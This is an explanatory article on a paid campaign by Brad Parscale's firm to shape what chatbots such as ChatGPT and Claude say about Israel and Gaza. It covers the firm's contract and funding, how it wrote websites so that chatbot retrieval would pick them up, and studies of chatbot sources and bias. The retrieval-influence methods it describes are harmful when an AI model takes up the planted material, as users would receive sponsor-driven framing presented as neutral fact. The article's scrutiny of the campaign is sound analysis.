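# How Brad Parscale's team tested AI answers about Israel and Gaza

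## The contract and how chatbots find their sources

Brad Parscale is an American political consultant who directed digital operations for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and managed his 2020 campaign. Since September 2025, his firm, Clock Tower X, has run a communications campaign in the United States on behalf of the Israeli government. Much of the campaign uses familiar methods such as videos, advertisements and text messages, but the firm also uses a newer one, publishing websites meant to influence what AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell people about Israel. In April 2026, Axios reported in *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* that Parscale's team had built an imitation AI platform and checked whether it drew on those websites. The value of this check depends on what Israel ordered from the firm and how chatbots find their sources.

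### The firms

Israel hired Parscale through intermediaries. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, traced the chain. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs works through the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. The agency engaged the media company Havas, which hired Clock Tower X. The Havas company named in the paperwork is Havas Media Germany, the Frankfurt branch of a French advertising group. Clock Tower X's contact on the Israeli side is Eran Shayovich, the ministry's chief of staff.

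News reports date the start of the work anywhere from August to late September 2025, mostly because they count from different events. Clock Tower X drafted the contract on 27 August, according to Responsible Statecraft. The parties signed it on 8 September, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate...* (2026). YAC News is an advocacy outlet that discloses its use of Claude in research and drafting. Parscale registered as a foreign agent on 18 September, and Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) dates the start of the work to that day.

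Fourteen of Clock Tower X's 18 team members work for Convergence Media, a Republican campaign firm led by the strategist Mike Shields, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money to His Longtime...* (2026). Parscale is also chief strategy officer of Salem Media Group, a conservative Christian broadcaster, and the contract called for pro-Israel messages in Salem's programmes.

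Another company, Market Brew, was responsible for the technical work on AI platforms. It sells software that models how search engines rank pages, so clients can adjust a page before a real search engine ranks it. According to Axios, Parscale's firm invests in Market Brew, so the contract sent work to a company in which the contractor had, or later acquired, a stake. Little else about the arrangement is public. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* records that Market Brew, Havas and OpenAI did not answer the Centre's questions in October 2025.

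### The public record

Most of what the public knows about the contract comes from filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their written contracts, every later change to them, and the material they distribute. Anyone can read the filings online, and filers swear to their truth under penalty of perjury.

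That makes the filings a better record than press summaries, which do not always agree, or the recollections of people promoting or attacking the campaign. The U.S. Department of Justice index lists nearly forty separate submissions of campaign material from Clock Tower X between late May and early August 2026. Parscale has used this openness as a defence. When the Washington Examiner put the findings of *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war...* to him, he replied that the newspaper had uncovered nothing, since the filings already disclosed it all. He also confirmed that the websites were meant to influence search results and chatbots.

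The filings give much less detail about method. The standard form has a box in which the agent must "describe fully the nature and method of performance" of the agreement. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) wrote only "Monthly fee for services." Elsewhere on the form, the firm describes its activity as communications, planning and media services for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. It does not mention chatbots anywhere on the form. The FARA filings show who paid whom, the wording of the agreement, and what the firm published, but not how Market Brew's software works or the results of its tests.

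### What Israel ordered in 2025

The original contract was more specific. Its stated purpose was the same campaign against antisemitism, and most of its terms were ordinary for a large advertising deal. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists the monthly quotas, which were at least 100 original pieces of video, audio, graphics or text and 5,000 variants of them, with 80 per cent made for the platforms used by Gen Z (people born from about 1997 on). The contract focused on young people because few of them supported Israel's military action in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft cites a Gallup poll from July 2025 that put support at 9 per cent among Americans aged 18 to 34.

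The firm also had to deliver 50 million paid impressions a month, the figure that news reports repeat most often. An impression is one appearance of an advertisement or post on someone's screen. The contract capped the price at $2 per thousand impressions, so 50 million would cost at most $100,000, about a fifteenth of what Havas was paying each month.

Two of the contract's provisions concern AI. One required "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations." GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, but the full phrase is not an established term in computing or marketing. It presumably means that chatbots' answers about Israel should frame the subject in a way that suits the client. The provision doesn't specify a chatbot or a set of questions. Unlike the clauses on videos and impressions, it also doesn't include a number,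 so it is hard to say what would count as delivering it.

The other provision covered monthly campaigns of search engine optimization, the long-established practice of getting a page to rank higher on Google or Bing. The contract called for using Market Brew's software to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives." The plan therefore included Market Brew from the beginning, initially for search engines, at least on paper.

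The Washington Examiner reports that the contract tied the evaluation of Clock Tower X to "sentiment movement" among the people its content reached. The firm also had to give Israel a research report on culture, demographics and sentiment within its first 30 days, which could have served as a baseline for measuring that movement. But measuring people's opinions would show almost nothing about whether the "GPT framing" clause succeeded, since opinions could change for reasons unrelated to chatbots, or stay the same even if chatbots' answers changed.

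### The money

Under the first contract, Havas paid $1.5 million a month for four months, through the end of December 2025, and Parscale's firm promised matching funds of its own. A new agreement followed on 26 December. Journalist Jack Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* and Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran for...* (2026) both describe it as an increase from $6 million to $9 million. The Washington Examiner breaks the $9 million into a $6 million lump sum and a $3 million "advertising budget". On 7 June 2026, Clock Tower X filed a schedule on Havas letterhead with seven monthly items of $4.5 million each, from April to October.

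The total in circulation is $46.5 million. It appears in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Drop Site News, and it agrees with the "more than $45 million" that Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) relays from the Wall Street Journal. The payments reach that figure only on one assumption:

| Agreement | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
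| September to December 2025, four months at $1.5 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Agreement of 26 December 2025 | $9 million | $15 million |
| April to October 2026, seven months at $4.5 million | $31.5 million | $46.5 million |

This total assumes that the $9 million came on top of the first $6 million. If the December agreement instead replaced the earlier one, as the phrase "from $6 million to $9 million" suggests, the total falls to $40.5 million. The higher total is probably right, because The Intercept reported, based on a FARA filing it made public in late May 2026, that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million from Havas, which fits $6 million plus $9 million. Axios had written in April that Israel had paid $9 million so far. Both reports can be true if Axios counted only the December agreement.

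Even so, $46.5 million is a poor measure of what Israel has spent on influencing chatbots. More than two thirds of it comes from the June schedule, which lists what Havas planned to pay but does not prove that it paid. All seven items on the schedule are labeled "Digital Advertising." These may include some website or AI work, but the document does not show how much.

The Intercept reported how the earlier money was divided. Its source is apparently the supplemental statement of 18 May 2026 that the Justice Department lists, a periodic report in which a foreign agent accounts for income and spending. About $6 million went to SparkFire Technologies, whose AI software holds text-message conversations with Americans. Shields's firm Portman Road Strategies received just under $5 million for media placement, polling, consulting and advertising. A Salem subsidiary received more than $500,000 for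 advertisements, and Three Tech, a software developer, received about the same.

Those four add up to roughly $12 million of the $15 million. The Intercept names no payment to Market Brew. If any Israeli money went to Market Brew for its work in that period, it came from the remaining $3 million or so, which also had to cover other suppliers and whatever Clock Tower X spent or kept. Parscale's matching funds could also have paid for some of the work. The cost of the AI work is therefore unknown, though it looks like a small part of the total for those first months.

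### Answers from training data

Several accounts of the contract, including the Quincy Institute's headline, describe Israel as paying to "train" chatbots. The word does not distinguish between two quite different ways a web page can affect an answer.

Developers train a model before releasing it to the public, and the text it learns from is called its training data. They collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the open web, and often use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software then removes duplicates and obvious junk. The model predicts each next fragment of a word from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. After trillions of predictions, those numbers hold a compressed and imprecise record of the text. Developers usually then train the model further on how to respond to people.

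If the chatbot answers a question without looking anything up, the whole answer comes from those numbers. A page that went online after the developer stopped collecting text has no effect until a later model replaces the current one. The chatbot also cannot trace a statement back to the page it came from, so the sources it names from memory are sometimes wrong or do not exist. A few hundred new articles are a tiny share of what has been written on a subject as heavily covered as Gaza. They would have more influence on a question that hardly anyone else has written about.

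Clock Tower X cannot train ChatGPT in this sense and can only publish pages that a developer's software might later collect.

### Answers after retrieval

Many chatbots can also search the web before answering, a step developers call retrieval. If a user asks whether there is a starvation policy in Gaza, the system turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to an index of web pages. That index may belong to another company. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on outside infrastructure for this, and that results can vary from one moment to the next. The index returns a ranked list of pages. The system opens some of them, or takes extracts, and places that text alongside the user's question. The model then writes its answer using both this text and what it learned in training.

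When a chatbot uses a search index, a new page can affect its answers within days, as soon as the index includes it. The page can disappear from the answers just as quickly if the ranking changes. A page that is missing from the index or ranked too low never reaches the model, and one that does reach it still competes with the other extracts.

A contractor with four months to show results would have good reason to prefer retrieval, and Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, describes the work in those terms. He told Axios that people can structure and source information so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve it, but that it is a misconception to think they can persuade the systems directly. He said this makes facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. That goal is narrower and more believable than "GPT framing results." But pages written for retrieval stay on the web, so they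 may also end up in the data for the next round of training.

Marketers call this kind of work generative engine optimization, which means writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite them. It grew out of search engine optimization, but a search engine shows a person ten links to choose from, whereas a chatbot chooses the passages itself and gives a finished answer. It therefore helps to write passages that make sense on their own and to word headings the way people word questions. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, found such headings in a related pro-Israel campaign, including "Is the IDF the most moral army in the world?" It added that influencing what a chatbot retrieves is not the same as retraining it.

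People in this trade usually measure success by citations, the sources a chatbot lists or links beside its answer, largely because they are easy to count. But a citation is only loosely related to how much a source influenced the answer. A chatbot may cite a page for a single date and take its argument from elsewhere, or use a page's phrasing and cite something else.

The citation is also the reader's only way to trace the material to its sponsor. FARA requires a notice on the campaign's material, and the websites carry one in their footers, naming Clock Tower X and the State of Israel. An extract from the middle of an article does not include the notice. The Intercept points out that a user of ChatGPT or Claude would have to ask for the sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to find out who paid for it.

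## What Axios reported about the tests

Axios published its story on 25 April 2026, seven months after Parscale registered as a foreign agent. Only three sentences in the short article deal with the tests, and other outlets have relied on them since. In October, Porath (2026) still credited Axios with the first report on how Clock Tower X did the work, in the +972 Magazine article *Israel's flailing chatbot army*.

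### The test and its result

According to Axios, Parscale believed that AI platforms drew mostly on anti-Israel information, and his team set out to get more favourable portrayals. The team created nine websites and tried to match their content to the way platforms like ChatGPT "think." It also ran simulations to see which content those platforms would be most likely to surface. It then built a "fake AI platform" and tested whether it pulled from the websites.

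Axios may have described two separate tests, with the team first running a simulation to decide what to write and later building the fake platform to check the finished pages. Or it may have described the same software twice. If the team used the same software to guide the writing and then to evaluate it, good results would not be very surprising.

Axios credits the fake platform to "the digital strategists," which could mean Parscale's staff, Market Brew or both. Market Brew probably did at least the modelling, because that is its business and the 2025 contract already called for its software. Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms* describes that software as a predictive AI platform.

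Axios reports that the team tested whether the fake platform pulled from the campaign websites but, oddly, not whether it did. In the next sentence, Axios reports that AI platforms are most likely to capture information that rests on solid sources, has a factual tone and is tightly organized. The team could have learned this from campaign pages that did well, from pages that failed, or from other publishers' pages that the fake platform used instead, so readers can't infer from it that the campaign websites did well.

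It is also unclear how well the team's tests support this finding. A convincing test would compare two versions of an article that differ in only one trait, such as whether they link to sources. Axios doesn't describe such a comparison. If the team only looked at which pages the fake platform picked, it would have had trouble separating the effects of the three traits, because carefully sourced articles tend to be well organized too.

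Others in the trade already follow similar advice. Porath describes the Hanover Institute, a supposed American think tank whose website published 124 "research papers" in nine days in August 2026. The Guardian traced it to Piro, another subcontractor working for Israel through Havas. Piro built the site with res.ai, a commercial service that analyses how chatbots find sources and shows companies how to write pages that chatbots will cite. The papers had an academic style and cited the World Bank and United Nations agencies. That a different contractor using a different tool settled on much the same kind of writing makes the team's finding more believable as a description of what these tools recommend, though both contractors could be following the same untested advice.

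### What a test like this measures

Axios doesn't describe the procedure step by step, but any test of whether a platform "pulled from" a website must, in its simplest form, work roughly like this. A tester asks the fake platform whether Hamas is a terrorist organization. The platform searches its collection of pages and picks, say, ten. If one of them comes from Factsignal, a campaign website with material on how Hamas's terrorist designation "reflects global consensus," the tester records a hit.

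A hit means that a stand-in selected a particular page. A live chatbot, with a different index and ranking method, might never find that page. If it did, its answer still might not favour Israel. The chatbot could present the article's argument as the Israeli government's position and then cite a United Nations report that contradicts it, and the tester would still record a hit.

A hit also doesn't show that the page is accurate. The Quincy Institute describes one campaign article that ties most of Gaza's journalists to terrorist groups, and another that raises doubts about the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom the Israeli military killed in 2024. A stand-in that rewards sources, a sober tone and clear organization could select such articles whether or not their claims are true.

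It isn't clear whether the fake platform wrote answers or only returned a list of pages. If it wrote answers, the team could have checked whether they were more favorable to Israel, but Axios mentions only the question of whether the platform pulled from the websites.

A fake platform can at best predict what chatbots tell people, so researchers have to look at the chatbots' own answers to find out. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* covers one study that did this, in which a company called Whitebox compared ChatGPT's answers about Israel across countries. In the United States, ChatGPT combined security concerns with questions about civilian casualties and international law, while in Spain it relied more on human rights language and European sources.

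### Stouffer's account of the aim

The test fits the modest aim Market Brew's Scott Stouffer described to Axios, which was to make facts eligible for retrieval. He called this "less about changing the conversation" and said the information had to be "structured, sourced, and aligned" to be eligible. He didn't say what it should align with, but presumably he meant the question being asked.

The team's finding includes the ideas behind two of those three words, "structured" and "sourced." The tests may have confirmed what Stouffer already thought, or the finding may simply restate the advice Market Brew gives its clients.

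It is easy for a page to be eligible, but an eligible page can still never appear in an answer. A good stand-in could help a page that falls short, for instance by showing that it ranks badly because its main point doesn't come until the eleventh paragraph.

The client had ordered more than that. The 2025 contract called for "GPT framing results," and Axios reports that the project aimed for a more favourable portrayal of Israel. Parscale described something in between, telling the Washington Examiner in March 2026 that it was "ethical and critical" to ensure that search and AI systems represented accurate information, because they now shape public understanding. If Stouffer is right about what publishers can achieve, the contract promised something that neither company could guarantee.

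Stouffer's distinction is less clear than it sounds. A chatbot that writes from five extracts may well give a different answer if a campaign page replaces one of them. Anyone who changes which facts a chatbot can find is trying to change the conversation, even if the method is indirect and unreliable. Stouffer's company also sells this work, so he has a commercial interest in how people see it. When he says "your facts," he skips the question of whether the material is true, and a chatbot retrieving it doesn't show that it is.

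### Details missing from the account

Axios doesn't give the questions the team asked the fake platform. This matters because a campaign page will match a question far more easily if the question uses the page's wording. People who know nothing about the page will phrase their questions differently.

Axios also did not report which topics were tested, and the campaign covers many. The Washington Examiner counted at least 11 websites in March, two more than Axios did a month later. They include Innovascope (Israeli technology), Econora (economic cooperation with the United States), Justorium (law) and a site criticizing Iran. A small website is more likely to influence an AI's answer to an obscure question about Israeli start-ups than to the question of whether Israel is starving Gaza, where it competes with large news organizations. An average across all topics could hide that difference.

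Axios names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as platforms that shape opinion, but it doesn't identify which models the fake platform imitated. These products can find different pages for the same question, and their developers change them often. A close imitation of one could poorly predict the answers of the others, or of the same product a few months later.

The number of runs is also unknown. A single answer from a live chatbot is weak evidence because the next one may differ. Digiday, an advertising trade publication, reports that most commercial tools for tracking brands in AI answers begin by asking a model about the brand hundreds or thousands of times. The team might have needed fewer runs if its fake platform always returned the same pages for the same question, but then the test would have left out one source of variation in real chatbots' answers.

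The story doesn't include a baseline for the tests either. If the fake platform chose a campaign page for 30 per cent of the questions, that would be impressive if the figure had been zero before the team revised its pages, but it would show no progress if the figure had already been 30 per cent. The result would also depend on which other pages the platform could choose from, since a campaign page would be chosen much more often from a collection with a few dozen rivals than from the open web.

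Axios also does not explain how the tests were scored. The same run could look like a failure or a success, depending on whether testers counted a page only if the platform ranked it first or if it appeared anywhere among fifty candidates.

The team may have good answers to all of this, and a contractor has commercial reasons to keep its methods private. The public filings don't include those answers. Even the updated agreement that Clock Tower X filed six weeks after the story appeared contains no tests, measures or results.

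### The claim of success

Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success, with popular AI systems using information from the websites in their responses. Results from a fake platform can't establish this; someone would have to question the live chatbots and examine their answers. The team may have done so, but Axios doesn't describe it. The team declined to provide data publicly, though it could have shown figures to its client in private.

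Even with data, the claim would be hard to assess, because much of what the websites publish is also available elsewhere. For example, many other sources report that the United States designates Hamas as a terrorist organization. If a chatbot mentions the designation without citing Factsignal, the team can't tell from the answer alone where the information came from. "Incorporating information" could also mean anything from repeating a whole line of argument to including one statistic in one answer.

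The team had an obvious reason to look for favorable results from chatbots, since the websites have few human readers and would look like failures if judged as ordinary publications. Most of them average a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute.

Axios reported the claim but wrote that the extent of the influence was unclear. ChatGPT cited none of the websites in Axios's own search. The Quincy Institute repeated the claim in July and noted the lack of data, but concluded from a separate analysis of chatbot answers and training data that the campaign was working.

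The client seems to have been less pleased with the campaign as a whole. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by Time, reports frustration in Jerusalem and quotes a complaint about Parscale: "He was supposed to make things better." Axios cites a Pew Research survey in which 60 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. This doesn't refute the team's claim, since chatbots could be using the websites while opinion worsens for other reasons, but it suggests that any success with chatbots was not enough to satisfy the client.

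### How the story changed in retelling

Axios blurred the line between the fake platform and the real ones. It reported that the team tested a fake platform, then that the team discovered what "AI platforms" in general are most likely to capture. Drawing that conclusion from the test assumes that the fake platform imitated the real ones well.

Other outlets widened the gap. Quds News Network's *Israel Hires Former Trump Advisor for $9M Campaign to Influence AI Platforms*, a retelling by a Palestinian outlet that credits Axios, differs from the original on several points:

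| Subject | Axios | Quds News Network |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tested | Whether a fake platform pulled from the websites | Whether "major platforms would pick up and reproduce" the content |
| What the team claimed | Popular AI systems incorporate information from the websites | The campaign has already influenced some AI-generated responses |
| What outsiders found | One ChatGPT search cited none of the websites | "Independent checks show mixed results" |

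The most important change is in how Quds News Network describes the test. Its wording suggests that the simulation revealed how ChatGPT and its competitors would behave, although a careful reader could work out what happened from the phrase "simulated AI environment." The word "reproduce" adds to the overstatement, because a system can select a page without repeating its content.

The line about mixed results has no basis in the Axios story, which reports a single unsuccessful search. The Washington Examiner had also failed to get citations a month earlier. However, Quds News Network was more careful than Axios on one point, writing that AI systems favour material that "appears factual," which does not imply that the material is accurate.

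Quds News Network is hostile to the campaign and had no reason to flatter Parscale, but its version makes his team's testing look more powerful than the original report does. Critics who want to raise the alarm and contractors who want to keep a client can both benefit from reports that the method works.

TRT World's *Israel hired former US campaign aide to lead AI influence project* made a smaller change. It says Parscale believed that "platforms like ChatGPT and Gemini" relied on anti-Israel information, while Axios referred only to AI platforms. Axios did not report that the team had measured a bias in ChatGPT and Gemini or tested its remedy on them, though someone who read both retellings could easily conclude that the team had done both.

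## Whether chatbots rely on sources critical of Israel

According to Axios, Parscale's project was based on the belief that AI platforms were "predominantly drawing on anti-Israel information." That belief contains at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that chatbots cite critical sources more often than friendly or neutral ones, that those sources make the answers more negative, and that the answers are unfair or wrong.

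Each claim needs its own evidence. To find out which sources chatbots cite, researchers have to ask live chatbots neutrally worded questions, record every source, and sort the sources by a rule that other people could apply. To test whether the sources change the answers, they have to vary the sources while keeping the question the same. To find out whether an answer is wrong, someone has to check it against the facts, because counting citations doesn't measure accuracy.

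### What chatbots cite

The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, published an analysis, *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News*, that provides evidence for the claim about citations. The site named Al Jazeera, a broadcaster funded by Qatar's government, as one of the two top sources that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity use on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

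The site got its information about sources largely by asking the chatbots. ChatGPT produced a "rough breakdown" of the outlets it had drawn on most in the past month. Al Jazeera and Reuters were "very frequent," the Associated Press and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz "frequent," and the New York Times and the Times of Israel "occasional." Gemini's list of reliable sources included +972 Magazine, Mondoweiss and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, all strongly critical of Israeli policy. Gemini left out pro-Israel groups on the ground that they do advocacy rather than journalism. Grok listed WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency, but no Israeli government source.

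ChatGPT can't look through its conversations with other users, so it couldn't have based a list like this on a count of what it cited in the past month. It generated a plausible answer, and one reason it gave was that universities such as Harvard and MIT recommend Al Jazeera. The lists may still resemble what ChatGPT actually cites, but the article includes no count of citations to check them against.

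The same method can support the opposite complaint. According to Cook (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI confesses it’s been trained to protect Israel*, John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat, asked Claude to summarize a United Nations report on media coverage of Gaza, and Claude attacked the report's author instead. The headline presents Claude as confessing to a pro-Israel bias, but Cook warns in the subtitle that chatbots only seem honest when they criticize themselves, which applies equally to the Free Beacon's lists.

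*AI-Amplified Narratives*, published in March 2026, six months after Israel hired Parscale, counted the sources that chatbots cited. It came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank that generally supports Israel. Its researchers wrote roughly 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, some neutral and some slanted towards one side. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, they typed the questions into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in a new chat and each ending with "Cite your sources." Al Jazeera was the third most cited source, behind Wikipedia and Congress.gov.

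| Questions | Share with an Al Jazeera citation |
|---|---|
| All three conflicts, all wordings | 52% |
| Gaza, neutral wording | 70% |
| Gaza, wording slanted towards Israel | 65% |
| Gaza, through the interface for software developers | 45% |
| Taiwan and China, neutral wording | 30% |

FDD counted 228 citations of Al Jazeera in total, too few to cover 52 per cent of the 500 or more answers it collected. FDD therefore seems to have counted a question if any of the three chatbots cited Al Jazeera, so someone who asks one chatbot one question would see Al Jazeera cited less often than the table suggests. The samples are also small. FDD had 20 neutral questions about Gaza, so the gap between 70 and 45 per cent is probably a difference of five questions.

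FDD acknowledges other problems: the chatbots changed during the study, a ceasefire in Gaza began on 10 October, and Claude started attributing some answers to general knowledge instead of citing sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools fabricated links and cited copied versions of articles, so even a careful count of citations may credit the wrong publisher.

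Still, FDD's figures are much better evidence than the chatbots' own lists. In a check relevant to the Free Beacon's method, FDD gave Claude the study's sources and asked which were aligned with a state. Claude missed WAFA and Iran's Press TV, and it named Cuba's state news agency, which wasn't on the list.

Al Jazeera features heavily in answers about Gaza. It is unclear whether sources critical of Israel outnumber friendly ones, because FDD sorted outlets by their ties to governments rather than their stance on Israel. FDD also reported no comparable share for Israeli newspapers.

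### Why Al Jazeera appears so often

Al Jazeera's prominence may have little to do with Israel. FDD attributes it to Al Jazeera being free, publishing a great deal in several languages, and letting AI companies' software read its pages, which many of its competitors don't allow. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, in which 71 per cent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. Allowing that access would help any free website, including Parscale's.

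Results for news on other subjects fit this explanation. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six models 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026, generated from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Al Jazeera's English site was among the ten most cited sources. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 hardly ever did, while Grok cited it 28.5 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the BBC's restrictions on AI companies and to how far each company respects them.

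*Revealed*, a paper by the British think tank IPPR, found a similar gap. The BBC was absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news questions. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58 per cent of its answers and the Telegraph, a conservative newspaper, in 4 per cent. The Guardian is often critical of Israel, so rules about which outlets chatbots can access could unintentionally tilt their sources on Gaza.

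American data also gives Parscale some indirect support. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which covers all topics, right-leaning outlets made up 0.3 to 1.2 per cent of the news sources that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models cited, compared with 14.5 to 26.3 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Conservative American outlets tend to be friendlier to Israel, so the models probably miss much sympathetic coverage. But most citations went to outlets in the political centre, and an outlet's place in American politics is only a rough guide to how it covers Gaza.

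### Comparing chatbots with search engines

If Google offered Al Jazeera just as often for the same questions, the 70 per cent share would reveal nothing peculiar to chatbots. FDD reports that comparison only for a few citations of more obscure sources, and not for Al Jazeera, which matters most to Parscale's case. ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese outlet aligned with Hezbollah, in answer to three questions for which Google's first 100 results didn't include it. That is decent evidence that chatbots sometimes turn up fringe sources that a person using Google would never see.

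*Digital Gatekeeping*, by Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to a baseline for search engines. In spring 2024 they used automated browsers to search Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. They then asked GPT-4o and paid human raters whether the news articles in the results favoured Israel or Palestine.

GPT-4o rated more of the articles as pro-Palestine than as pro-Israel, while the human raters rated more of them as pro-Israel. A claim that chatbots draw "predominantly" on anti-Israel information may therefore depend on who classifies the sources.

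On Google and DuckDuckGo, the top three results tended to be more favourable to Israel than the full list. A chatbot that reads only a few pages could therefore get a different mix from a person who keeps scrolling, and the difference might help Israel.

These results can't replace the Google figures missing from FDD's study. The searches took place about eighteen months earlier and used different wording, including loaded phrases such as "Hamas rapes." A proper comparison would put the same questions to a chatbot and a search engine on the same day and from the same place, and have the same people rate both sets of sources.

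### Whether the sources change the answers

The choice of source matters a great deal for facts about recent events. Suzgun and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of the models' errors occurred because the models failed to find the right page. When a model found a different page on the same subject, it usually repeated that page faithfully. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered with the 10 to 12 per cent given in English-language sources. A chatbot could likewise repeat a casualty figure for Gaza from whichever page it finds.

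The tone of the sources may carry over less into the answers. FDD found that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited, which doesn't fit well with the idea that critical sources make answers negative. FDD considers this a danger because readers who follow the links will find stronger views.

One of its examples is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT answered that Israel controlled more than 50 per cent of Gaza, while citing an Al Jazeera headline with a figure of 70 per cent and a Palestinian organization's page with 81 per cent. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 70 per cent counted "no-go zones" and the 81 per cent included areas under displacement orders, which are not quite the same as areas under military control.

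The Free Beacon suggests that reliance on outlets like Al Jazeera may explain the chatbots' answers on genocide. ChatGPT said there was strong evidence that Israel was committing genocide, but added that no court had conclusively ruled on it. The Free Beacon's explanation is possible, but United Nations reports, human rights groups or the model's training data could have produced the same answer. Separating these explanations would require asking the question repeatedly with and without Al Jazeera among the sources, which neither the Free Beacon nor FDD did.

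Whitebox's comparison of countries, which Ynet covered, comes a little closer to showing that sources affect the answers, because the prompts were identical and ChatGPT's sources and answers both varied by country. But the user's language also varied, so the sources may not have caused the different answers. Whitebox's business is tracking how countries and brands appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in finding that sources matter.

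Chatbots can read propaganda without repeating it. NEWSru.co.il's *Исследование NPR* (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In the test, chatbots with web access recognized and rebutted false narratives from Russia, China and Iran in most cases, and did better than search engines.

### The Anti-Defamation League's studies

Other researchers have scored chatbots' answers without tracing their sources. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism and supports Israel, published *Generating Hate* in March 2025. Its researchers asked GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama to respond to 86 statements about Jews, Israel, the war in Gaza and conspiracy theories by choosing one of four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree." Each model gave 8,600 answers, 34,400 in total, and the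 ADL scored them from 1 to 4, with 4 as the least biased.

Llama, Meta's model, did worst overall, but GPT and Claude showed the most bias against Israel by the ADL's measure. GPT had the lowest average of the four models on half the statements about the war, and Claude refused to respond to several statements about Israel and the war.

*Top AI models show anti-Jewish, anti-Israel bias* (Stub, 2025) reports that all four models strongly rejected the statement that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks. When the statement blamed "the Jews" instead, Claude, Gemini and Llama had average scores from 2.65 to 2.71, which fall between mild disagreement and mild agreement.

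Meta objected that people usually ask open-ended questions and don't make a chatbot pick from a list, which is a fair criticism. The ADL's prompts also asked for "the most likely answer" to each statement, which a model could take as a request to guess what most people would choose. The averages leave out refusals, which made up 26 per cent of Llama's responses and 1 per cent of Gemini's.

The ADL concedes that using one scale for every statement risks confusing factual errors with prejudice. On contested statements about Israeli policy, the score also measures how close a model came to the answer the ADL considers unbiased, so a critic of Israel could score the same responses quite differently.

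The ADL's later index, reported in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), used more realistic tasks. The ADL held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, using open-ended questions, longer conversations, document summaries and images as well as survey questions. Both people and AI systems assessed the responses. The models were generally better at rebutting old tropes about Jews than at rebutting claims about Zionists.

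Claude scored highest on the index, with 80 out of 100, followed by ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49), Llama (31) and Grok (21). Ten months earlier, the ADL had singled out Claude and GPT for bias against Israel. Both the models and the test had since changed. In 2025 the ADL suggested that refusing to answer might be a kind of bias. The ADL's Daniel Kelley says in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* that a model scored higher on the index if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why. One such request was for talking points supporting an article that denied the Holocaust.

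A model's response to a request like that is important, but it shows little about what the model tells someone who asks how many people have died in Gaza. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), a page that the Israeli government paid for and Piro distributed on its behalf, draws much the same distinction. It warns against treating what users can trick a model into producing as the model's normal behaviour.

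The numbers on the same page are less carefully presented. Its opening paragraph reports that attempts to draw biased content from six models succeeded between 0 and 76 per cent of the time, "averaging 75.7%." The six rates it lists average about 51 per cent. Those six rates cover only antisemitic content, while the 75.7 per cent figure covers eight kinds of bias, and a reader of the opening paragraph could easily miss the difference.

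### Audits that find a different lean

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that depends less on anyone's view of Israel. The researchers wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios in which one country commits a war crime or another violation against a second country, then swapped the two names. If a model describes the same act as an "invasion" by one country and a "security operation" by the other, it is treating them differently. The researchers tested seven models that anyone can download and had Claude score how much each pair of answers differed, from 0 to 15.

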